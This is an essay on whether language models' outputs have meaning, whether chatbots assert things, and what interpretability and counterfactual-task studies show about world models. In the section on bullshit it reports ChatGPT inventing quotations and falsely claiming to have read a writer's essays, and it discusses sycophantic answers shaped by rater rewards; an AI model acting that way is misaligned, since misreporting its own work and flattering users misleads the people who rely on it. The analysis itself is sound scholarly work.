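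But models produce sentences that nobody has written before, so there is no original to copy. Lederman and Mahowald consider simpler programs to address this problem. One picks single words at random from human text. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program outputs "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the words are in that order only by chance, and they judge that the string as a whole means nothing. Another program takes that sentence and replaces the name with a random one. It might output "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. They suggest that language models similarly preserve intelligibility, since a model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text but would produce gibberish if it were trained on gibberish.

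Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model isn't sensitive to intelligibility at all. They imagine a community whose language looks exactly like English but has very different meanings. A model trained on its texts would end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. But those texts would be just as intelligible to their writers, so the example changes what the texts mean without changing whether they are intelligible. A photocopier would also produce the same marks in both communities, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies typically have meaning.

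Lederman and Mahowald raise a more serious problem for bibliotechnism themselves. They propose asking a model to draw a new picture out of typed characters, name parts of it and describe it using those names. Suppose the model draws this:

```
      /\      o
     /  \
    /____\
    |    |
    |_[]_|
```

The model calls the small circle "Quillip" and adds that Quillip is to the right of the house. That seems to be true, and "Quillip is inside the house" would be false. If a user asks the model to put Quillip on the roof, it might redraw the picture with the circle there. Yet "Quillip" can't have inherited its reference from the training text, because the circle didn't exist until the model drew it.

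Lederman and Mahowald described this task without running it, though they expected models to manage it. They consider whether a person's intentions could supply the reference:

- The raters in post-training might supply it. But a base model, which has had no raters, could presumably do the task too.
- The developers might intend in advance that whatever names the model produces will refer, just as a thermometer's maker intends it to report temperatures nobody has thought of. But suppose two teams build identical models, one for chatting and the other for measuring how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred.
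- The user who asked for the picture might supply it. But a random text generator could have produced the same request by chance, and they think "Quillip" would still refer to the circle.
- The reader might supply it, which they consider the most promising answer. But a reader can also interpret marks that the wind has left in the sand.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest a simpler explanation: the model intends "Quillip" to name the circle. According to interpretationism, a theory defended by Daniel Dennett and others, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. Attributing this intention to the model predicts how it will answer all sorts of questions about Quillip. So anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true has some reason to think that models have intentions. This conclusion is modest, since Lederman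 and Mahowald think rabbits and spiders have intentions too.

Stone and Stojnić hold that people coin words by making conventional moves in a conversation. "I'll call the circle Quillip" is such a move, and every other word in it already has a meaning. When a model produces this sentence, it might therefore introduce a name through the conventions of English, without intending to. The model could then add new names, which a library can't do, without needing a mind.

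Lederman and Mahowald ran a simpler test, in which they asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take Starlight to be Robespierre. But GPT-4 also credited Starlight with a famous pamphlet on the rights of the third estate, which better fits the abbé Sieyès, who died in old age. If the name refers to whoever fits the description, it may not refer to anyone. It could still refer to the person GPT-4 chose, but only if GPT-4 had chosen someone. Researchers could check by stopping a model after the first sentence and having it finish the description many times. If some versions were about Robespierre and others about Danton, the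 model probably hadn't chosen anyone at that point.

### Meaning something by an utterance

Paul Grice gave the standard account of what it is for a person to mean something. Suppose a man leaves someone else's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that a detective will suspect its owner. He intends the detective to believe something, but he doesn't tell him anything, and the plan works only if the detective fails to recognize his intention. Grice concluded that a speaker means something by an utterance only if she intends:

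1. her hearer to respond in a certain way, such as by believing something
2. him to recognize that she intends this
3. his recognition to be part of his reason for responding that way

Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have such intentions, although they think chatbots' sentences are meaningful. Post-training rewards particular texts, and it may not consistently favour texts that express a particular claim. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right and says he thinks it's P. A model trained to please might answer "Yes, it's P" when P is right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q is, just because raters like "Yes". The rewards also reflect what past raters liked, not what the current user believes. Grice's third condition is even harder to meet, because it requires the model to intend the user to form a belief by recognizing the model's intention.

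Assertion may have a further requirement. Some philosophers define it by the kind of intention Grice described, while others, including Brandom, define it by the commitment the speaker undertakes. A related view adds that the speaker must be open to sanction, such as a rebuke or loss of trust, if what she says turns out to be false.

Reto Gubelmann (2024) denies that current models can perform speech acts. He argues that using language is, apart from niche cases, a way of acting, and that acting requires intentions, which only autonomous organisms have. Language models, in his view, are mechanisms whose purposes come from outside, though he allows that they may slowly be moving towards autonomy. The claim about organisms is the weak point, because even if what matters is that a system directs itself, it remains to be shown that only living things can do that.

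### Between asserting and not asserting

Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn set two conditions for assertion. A system's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to penalize it. A base model fails the first condition because its outputs only continue text. A model post-trained for accuracy may meet that condition, but they argue that the model still fails the second. A user can stop trusting a chatbot, but it is hard to see how that would penalize the chatbot.

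*Asymmetric Communication* treats a system's answerability as dependent on its position in a social practice. On this view, no test score could establish that a system asserts things, though the paper leaves open whether future institutions could give a system such a position. But if assertion requires that position, we can infer very little about what models can do from the fact that they don't assert, because that fact depends on our institutions.

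Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne (2024) see good reasons both for and against saying that chatbots make assertions, and they propose an intermediate category, proto-assertion. They base it on how children learn to assert. A toddler who says "Doggy gone" does something much like asserting before anyone can hold her fully responsible for it. The comparison is good, though a chatbot may not be developing toward full responsibility as the toddler is.

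Perhaps the company that deploys a chatbot makes the assertion, with the chatbot as its proxy. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and made the airline pay. But legal responsibility doesn't show that the airline asserted anything, because the airline would also be responsible for things that involve no assertion, such as ice on its steps.

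Proxy assertion works best when designers decide what the system will say. A bank can assert something through a form letter because its staff wrote the template, even though they have never heard of the customer addressed as "you". Stone and Stojnić point out that nobody at a chatbot company decides the content of an answer in this way. A company could still adopt the answers as its own by promising to honour them, much as it might authorize a spokesperson without seeing their words in advance.

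### The charge of bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that "bullshit" describes ChatGPT's false statements better than "hallucination", which suggests a fault in its perception. They distinguish hard bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, from soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. They think ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit.

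In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. It praised the essays and quoted lines she hadn't written. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word," though it hadn't retrieved the texts.

Calling this "bullshit" seems fair, but the charge is hard to combine with the view that the outputs are meaningless. Stone and Stojnić use Guinzburg's conversation with ChatGPT to argue that critics need the outputs to have their ordinary meaning, because otherwise ChatGPT's claim to have read the essays couldn't be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that readers treat the output as if a competent speaker had written it, and that the claim is false only within this pretence. This reply is coherent, but it oddly makes a plain falsehood depend on what the reader imagines.

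### From "it answered" to beliefs and intentions

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the opposite extreme. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers when someone asks it what the capital of France is. Someone who answers a question typically does so on purpose and because of what she believes. They conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and intentions, and that it really asserts things. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that their position is neutral on whether ChatGPT is conscious.

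The word "answered" is ambiguous in this argument. If it means only that ChatGPT produced a sentence that resolves the question, everyone can agree that ChatGPT answered, but it doesn't follow that ChatGPT has beliefs and intentions. A railway display also answers, in this sense, the question of when the next train leaves. If "answered" means an intentional act, the argument assumes what a sceptic denies. Cappelen and Dever devote a chapter to arguing that such descriptions are neither loose talk nor pretence. But Stone and Stojnić observe that people also say a medical test "found" something, without thinking that the test was looking for it. They add that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a chatbot's communicative intentions would be.

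Cappelen and Dever reply to sceptics who say that text prediction fully explains what a model does. If what it does includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded that models understand, and if it doesn't, she has assumed that they don't. This reply overlooks that both sides could describe the behaviour neutrally, as producing certain strings in certain circumstances, and then ask whether beliefs and intentions help to explain it. Lederman and Mahowald take this approach with their picture task, which makes it a better argument that models have intentions than simply saying that a model "answered" a question.

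### Training for accuracy and pursuing goals

If a word's reference comes from its history, post-training makes little difference to it, because a base model's words already have that history. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* also holds that post-training mainly adjusts a model's output and leaves its core semantic abilities largely intact. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree because they think rewards for accuracy can give internal states the function of tracking the world.

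Post-training matters more for assertion. When developers reward true answers, describing the world becomes part of the answers' function, as Butlin and Viebahn require. The charge of soft bullshit is then less apt, at least on subjects where the reward actually depends on truth. It still fits when raters reward flattery, which may partly explain what ChatGPT told Guinzburg.

Agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps, come closer to having intentions. On one influential theory, an intention is a commitment that limits what a person considers doing later. An agent that drafts a plan for repairing a program, keeps to it for hours and rejects steps that conflict with it shows something similar. Stone and Stojnić aren't persuaded, because they think added instructions, search results and written reasoning only constrain the choice of text.

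That seems right about search results but less convincing when the reward depends on an outcome. Suppose an agent needs a colleague to know that a file has moved. It sends a message, sees from her reply that she has misunderstood, and rephrases it. If it does this reliably across different people and wordings, the aim of producing that belief explains its behaviour better than a preference for any particular text does. This would be good evidence for the first of Grice's three intentions. To find evidence for the others, researchers could check whether the agent makes it clear that it is telling her something, or would just as readily leave the file where she will stumble on it.

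### Learning from words that nobody meant

People learn a lot from chatbots, whether or not the chatbots mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give an example in which a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot outputs that a bat is a mammal and can fly. They hold that nothing determines what "bat" means in this output, but the reader naturally takes it to mean the animal and may learn something true. They call such a meaning "ersatz" because the reader supplies it by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the sentence.

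If a model's output isn't an assertion, it isn't testimony either, so a reader can't justify believing it on the grounds that someone vouched for it. She can still learn from it as people learn from a thermometer, whose readings depend on the temperature. But she needs a good reason to think that the output would have been different if the facts had been different. An ant trail that happened to spell out a true sentence about bats would give her no such reason.

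A thermometer measures one thing, and its owner can test how reliable it is. But a chatbot may be reliable about bats and unreliable about whether it has read an essay, and sound equally confident about both. The journalist Ezra Klein asked GPT-5 to find a camp for his children on two odd days and got almost a dozen suggestions. He could confirm that all of them were real, and he enrolled his children in one. Guinzburg caught the invented quotations because she had written the essays herself.

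## What has been found inside language models

A chatbot's wording doesn't show whether its answer depends on a record of the facts or only on a familiar phrase, but researchers can sometimes find out by probing the model's internal activity and intervening on it. The cleanest experiments use small networks and artificial data, because the researchers then know exactly what there is for the network to represent.

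### A network that learned from Othello games

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Because a disc may change colour several times, a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in such lists. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The researchers didn't give it the rules or any information about the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because the error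 rate on unseen games was still 0.02% when the researchers chose one of the four opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

They then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activity, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. A more powerful probe, a small neural network, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained Othello-GPT, so training had added a lot of information about the board.

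To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activity mid-game until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They had to repeat the adjustment at several layers because later layers partly restored the original board. If the network used the board to choose moves, its new predictions should have been legal on the edited board. Across 1,000 positions, the new predictions averaged 0.12 errors (legal moves missed or illegal moves included) on the edited board, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions.

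The edits worked just as well on another 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, with an average of 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edits. This is the study's most impressive result, because no game in the training data could have led to those boards. Othello-GPT therefore has a minimal world model, since its internal activity tracks the state of the board and its predictions depend on that activity. However, Othello is a very small domain, and the random games used for training contain nothing about how to win.

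### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong categories. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from that player's point of view. Accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. They could also change a disc's owner simply by adding a vector to the activity at each layer, after which the network's move predictions contained an average of 0.10 errors. A probe may therefore fail only because the network divides up the domain differently from the researchers.

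Nanda and colleagues also found signs that Othello-GPT uses a shortcut. From the middle of the game onwards, it often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so the network may not need to compute who owns every disc. But editing the network's internal board late in the game still changed the predicted moves as expected, so the network apparently uses both the board and the shortcut.

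In 2024 other researchers examined how Othello-GPT computes the board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, summarize the 2024 result as "bags of heuristics" rather than a coherent world model. One heuristic might be that if I play A4 when B4 is yours and C4 is mine, B4 becomes mine. The network seems to use many such rules that each cover a small area, whereas a person needs only a single rule that applies to every line on the board.

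This doesn't refute the earlier experiments, since a network that assembles its representation of the board from local rules still uses that representation. But it does count against the claim that Othello-GPT grasps the rules of Othello in a compact form, which someone who thinks of understanding as compression would look for. Local rules may also fail in unusual positions that none of them covers.

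The basic finding also holds for chess, a harder game. In 2024 Adam Karvonen trained a similar network on records of games between people. Linear probes could read the board from the network's activity and estimate the players' skill, which helps to predict their next move.

### The impossible map of Manhattan

Legal moves are weaker evidence of a world model than they seem. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only when the chosen column is full.

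Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whether a network treats equivalent situations alike. For example, if two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, they can take the same routes from there. The researchers built a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and used the start and end points of real taxi rides to generate driving directions. They trained transformers to predict the next direction ("east", "north" and so on) in three sets of routes: the shortest routes, routes that would be shortest if traffic changed the lengths of the streets, and random routes.

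Nearly all the turns the trained networks predicted were legal. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. The table shows how the networks did on harder tests. In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one, and the network had to continue from there.

| Training routes | Current intersection read correctly by a probe | Score for treating equivalent routes alike | Valid routes with detours at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 50% |
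|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, adjusted for traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the map implied by the networks' directions. Their algorithm used real streets whenever it could, but the resulting maps still contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Random mistakes don't explain this, because when the researchers added them to correct directions at the same rate as the networks' mistakes, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

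The best-known of these impossible maps comes from the network trained on random routes, which also coped best with detours. A network can therefore be quite good at finding a new route even when its directions don't fit any possible city. The test of equivalent routes is also very strict, because a network fails on a pair if even one continuation has a probability above 1% after one route and below 1% after the other. Even so, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and collapsed after a few detours, which is strong evidence that it has no globally coherent world model. The probes show that it has information about the taxi's location, but nobody edited that information to find out whether the network used it.

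The training data made a large difference in Othello too. A network trained on championship games failed the same coherence tests and couldn't recover from unexpected moves, while one trained on random games did well. Experts and efficient taxi drivers rarely get into odd situations, so their records contain little about how to get out of them.

Later work suggests the taxi result depends partly on the network's design. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the test with 48-layer networks and found that adding layers helped substantially, while widening them hardly helped. It also changed the test trips so that they didn't require planning further ahead than the training routes had. But the 2024 network trained on random routes already had 48 layers, so depth can't be the whole explanation.

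Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, attribute part of the problem to next-token prediction. Suppose one route runs from A through C to E, and another from B through D to E. Training a model to predict only the next step does little to make it represent A and B alike, even though both routes lead to E. In small street networks, the model's internal activity was no more alike for positions that led to the same place two steps later than for random pairs. Training the model to predict two steps ahead made its activity for those positions noticeably more alike.

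In a simple version with only these two routes, this training also strengthened a connection from A to D that neither route contained. Zhong and colleagues call such shortcuts structural hallucinations. They report that an additional training signal, which compares the network's predictions with its own later internal states, reduces these hallucinations and makes routes more robust.

Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models in 2024, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, scoring 0.21 out of 1 on this test. The best of the eight models scored 0.53. These models are now old, but the result illustrates why a correct final answer doesn't establish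 that a model has kept a consistent record of the possibilities.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns a general law like Newton's.

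Researchers trained a neural network on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of new orbits had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to output the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. A network that had already learned this law should need very few examples to predict the force.

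The predicted forces were poor, even for our own solar system. The researchers also used a program to find the formula that best fit the predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula each time, and none made physical sense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A comparison system given the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law every time.

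The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the comparison system was given the planets' masses, and the orbits contained little information about them. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move, and these effects cancel, so its orbit hardly depends on its own mass. The simulated planets also didn't pull on one another. The lack of information about mass might explain some of the transformer's errors, but not why the formulas also got the role of distance wrong, since the transformer did receive the positions.

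The study is strong evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a representation of the underlying causes. If understanding is explanation, the transformer would be missing what matters most. But the result leaves open whether a different transformer could learn the law. Vafa and colleagues cite another kind of network that recovered it from orbital data after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up on which built-in assumptions a transformer needs, notes that the reason for the original failure was unclear.

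The 2025 study also used Othello. The researchers gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained networks to predict the labels from a few examples. A network that had the board available should have given the same label to any two lists of moves that led to the same board. The transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70, about the same as an untrained one (0.71). When the researchers trained a network to output the board, it often got some discs wrong but still got exactly the right set of legal moves.

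These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board to predict moves, but such networks don't readily reuse it for other tasks. A person who can see which moves are legal, by contrast, can just as easily count the black discs. The network's world model is minimal in this respect too, since the information it keeps depends heavily on the one task it learned.

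### Places, dates and programs

A world model is harder to find in a network trained on ordinary text, because the text is about almost everything and there is no single correct board to look for. Researchers have therefore started with features they can check. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of many places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' activity. In the largest model, the probes accounted for about 91% of the variation in coordinates for places around the world, but only about 36% for places within New York City. Similar probes could estimate when historical figures had died and when songs, films and books had come out.

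A probe might achieve this by learning that French-sounding names belong near a certain spot. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probes' training. The probes then got the absolute positions of those countries' cities wrong, but tended to place them in the right direction relative to everywhere else. This suggests part of the map is in the model's activity and the probe supplies the rest.

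Simple word statistics contain some of the same information. In 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan estimated the positions of American cities from word patterns in text, which was possible because writers tend to mention nearby cities in similar contexts. The Llama 2 result therefore shows that the model's activity preserves some geographic structure, which is part of what a minimal world model requires. Reading a map from the activity doesn't show that the model uses the map to answer questions.

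Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained a transformer on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Before each program, the text showed examples of the grid before and after the program ran, but never the steps in between. Probes could still read from the transformer's activity where the robot would be, and which way it would face, partway through a program. The probes became more accurate as the transformer got better at writing correct programs.

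The probe might have learned to work out the robot's position from activity that contained only a list of the instructions. To test this, Jin and Rinard reassigned the meanings of the instructions, so that an instruction to move might count as a turn, and trained new probes to read the resulting positions from the transformer's activity. If the probes had been computing the positions themselves, they should have learned the new meanings as easily as the old ones. The new probes did worse, which suggests that the activity already reflected what the instructions do.

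This is closer to what Gupta and Pruthi mean by a world model than a map of cities is, because their kind of model has to track objects and the rules by which their states change. But Jin and Rinard changed what the probes were looking for, not the transformer's activity, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that the transformer used the robot's position. It also doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument about Java, because the model they imagine never sees a program's inputs or outputs, while Jin and Rinard's transformer saw examples of both and had to infer what happened in between.

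### The Golden Gate Bridge

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can find features that researchers did not think to look for. It is an extra network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Researchers then examine which texts activate each item. They need this method because a layer of the model represents many more features than it has neurons, so one neuron may help represent dozens of unrelated things.

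In 2024 researchers at the AI company Anthropic used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of features. Beckmann and Queloz discuss one for the Golden Gate Bridge. It activated for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for photographs of it, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the Anthropic researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" instead of saying that it was an AI without a body.

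Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that Claude has something that works like a concept of the bridge. The range of inputs supports them, since a feature that responds to both Japanese text and a photograph isn't tied to any particular string. The intervention is less conclusive, because it set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, a value that never occurs in ordinary use. It shows that the feature can affect the output, but we would have better evidence of what the feature normally does if turning it off left Claude unable to answer ordinary questions about the bridge.

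The method may also be unreliable. Beckmann and Queloz cite studies in which sparse autoencoders split one feature into several, merged features or picked up statistical accidents. Even if the Golden Gate feature is a genuine representation, it represents only one thing. A world model would also have to preserve relations between things, such as the bridge connecting San Francisco to Marin County.

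### Two-step recall and planned rhymes

To answer the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a person might first think of Texas and then of Austin. A language model could do the same, or it could have learned to associate "Dallas" and "capital" directly with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence of this kind. They found features for Texas that were active even though the prompt never mentioned Texas, and that promoted "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

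This is better evidence than the map of cities, because the intervention changed a relation and produced the right new answer. It supports the idea that the model has a minimal world model, covering a few facts about American states. The researchers also found a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the one through Texas, so the model used an association as well. A 2024 study by Sohee Yang and colleagues found a similar mixture in Llama 2 models. The evidence for the intermediate step was good with some kinds of question but much weaker with others, and the evidence that the models then used that step was also weaker.

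Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and asked for the second. Before the model wrote any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The model normally ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In a test with 25 poems, they inserted features for a word they chose, and the model ended its line with that word about 70% of the time.

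The experiment refutes the idea that a model trained to predict the next token can't take later ones into account. It shows that Claude had a word ready in advance and wrote a line that led up to it. But it provides little evidence about models of the world, because it doesn't show that Claude can run a model of a domain offline.

These findings come from an approximation of Claude, in which the researchers replaced part of the model with components that were easier to interpret. They then tested their conclusions on the original model. They reported that the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples therefore show that Claude can work this way, but not how often it does.

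### A workspace for many tasks

The Othello network's representation of the board was useful for predicting moves but hard to reuse. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) bears on this problem by arguing that the representations a language model can put into words form a global workspace. In the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory, a global workspace is a shared store from which many otherwise separate processes, such as memory, planning and speech, can take information.

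If that is right, a model could use its record that Dallas is in Texas equally well to name the state's capital, list neighbouring states or plan a drive. A person who understands something can usually put it to many uses, so this would make the model's knowledge more like understanding. The direct test is to edit one such representation and see whether the answers to many unrelated questions change together. But a workspace doesn't have to contain an accurate or coherent picture, since a person can put a false belief to many uses too. The claim is about how a model shares information, and on its own it isn't evidence that the model has a "world model" in any sense of the term.

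### What a probe can miss

The main weakness of probes is that they may recover information that the model itself doesn't represent. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) illustrates this with a pond. If someone throws in block letters that spell a word, a sensitive enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean the pond represents the word.

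In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained networks of different sizes on the board game Othello. Even a single-layer network chose legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read most of the board from the activity of single-layer networks, but editing the board state in that activity didn't change their moves as it should have. A four-layer network did use the board state to choose its moves. In an eight-layer network, edits worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, even though probes could read the board there with 99.5% accuracy. The network had probably already used the board state to choose its move before those layers.

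A failed intervention is not conclusive either. Li and colleagues found that later layers can undo an edit, and a model with two ways of reaching an answer may use the one that was not edited. Interventions are most informative when they produce a specific change that the researchers predicted, such as the answer "Sacramento" or a new set of legal moves.

Probes for truth have also had trouble with negation. Several researchers have tried to read from a model's activity whether it represents a statement as true, which might show when an assistant is saying something it represents as false. In 2023 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes able to tell true statements from false ones often did little better than guessing when the statements contained "not". The probes may have learned to detect whether words belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do even in the false sentence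 "Paris is not the capital of France".

One kind of probe was supposed to avoid this by requiring that a statement and its negation get opposite answers. Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out that properties other than truth also meet this requirement. If most people believe a statement, they generally disbelieve its negation, so the probe might be tracking popular opinion.

The failure on negated sentences was partly due to the probes. In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler found two directions in the activity of several models. One separated true from false statements whether or not they were negated, and the other also separated them, but with the two sides swapped for negated statements. Earlier probes had mixed the two directions, and a probe that kept them apart handled negation much better. The models' activity therefore contained more information about truth than Levinstein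 and Herrmann's tests had suggested. But a truth probe would give the same reading whether a model marked "Paris is the capital of France" as true because it has a map of Europe or because it has seen the sentence thousands of times.

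## What errors and failures on altered tasks show

Slightly changing a question can help show whether someone has memorized the answer or knows the subject, and researchers test language models this way. Many critics have drawn the strong conclusion that a system that solves a task but fails a trivial variant never understood the task.

### From failure to absence

The argument needs four premises to reach its conclusion:

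1. The system solves a familiar task.
2. It fails a variant that anyone who grasped the familiar task could also solve.
3. The variant is no harder in itself.
4. Nothing unrelated to the task, such as unclear instructions or too little room for the answer, caused the failure.
5. So the system solved the familiar task without grasping it, probably by remembering answers or relying on a superficial cue.

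Millière and Buckner note that models able to solve advanced mathematical problems can still fail variations on the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Suppose a user asks about one kilogram of metal and two of feathers, and a model answers that they weigh the same. The new question is if anything easier than the well-known riddle, so the model has evidently answered this question from memory. The error doesn't show that the model fails to understand weight, because a distracted person who understands weight might make the same mistake.

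In most studies the third and fourth premises are much harder to establish.

### Adding in base nine

In base nine, the digits run from 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. In the sum 27 + 62, the right-hand column is 7 + 2, which makes nine, written as 0 with 1 carried. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1, which also makes nine, so the answer is 100. (In base ten, the sum is 25 + 56 = 81.) Children learn the same procedure for base ten, except that they carry at ten. Someone who had only memorized base-ten sums might answer 89, which isn't a valid number in base nine because it contains the digit 9.

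In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and three other models 11 counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with one default assumption changed. They also checked that the models could follow the changed assumption, for instance by asking which number follows another in base nine. The table shows some of GPT-4's results when it was prompted to think step by step.

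| Task | What changed | Correct, familiar version | Correct, altered version | Passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base nine instead of base ten | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Work out what a Python program outputs | Positions in a list start at 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Say whether a chess opening is legal (chance is 50%) | Knights and bishops swap starting places | 88% | 54% | 100% |
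| Complete a set in the card game SET | One matching rule reversed | 100% | 61% | 96% |
| Say whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |

GPT-4 did better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16 (60% and 74%) than in bases 9 and 11 (39% and 57%). Bases 9 and 11 are closer to ten, but programmers use 8 and 16, so there is more text about them. With four-digit numbers, GPT-4 still got 83% right in base ten but only 15% in base nine. One would expect this if it had memorized much of its base-ten arithmetic.

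But GPT-4 had done more than memorize sums. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, its accuracy on two-digit sums in base nine rose to 88%. Those examples can't contain the answers to a thousand other sums, and a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so GPT-4 must already have had most of what it needed to add in base nine. It is therefore too strong to say that GPT-4 never grasped the task. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

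They also concede that there may be no objective way to make two versions equally difficult. For example, sums in base nine have slightly more digits on average, and base eleven needs an extra digit symbol. They expect that people could cope with the altered tasks given enough time, but didn't test any. Most adults would surely be slower in base nine, and without human scores nobody can tell how unusual GPT-4's drop was.

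### Ciphers, kiwis and shuffled alphabets

A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message says, so it allows a fairer comparison than base nine. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. They repeated the test in 2024 with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It was much more accurate, but its accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was. It decoded 92% of the most likely messages correctly and 47% of the least likely.

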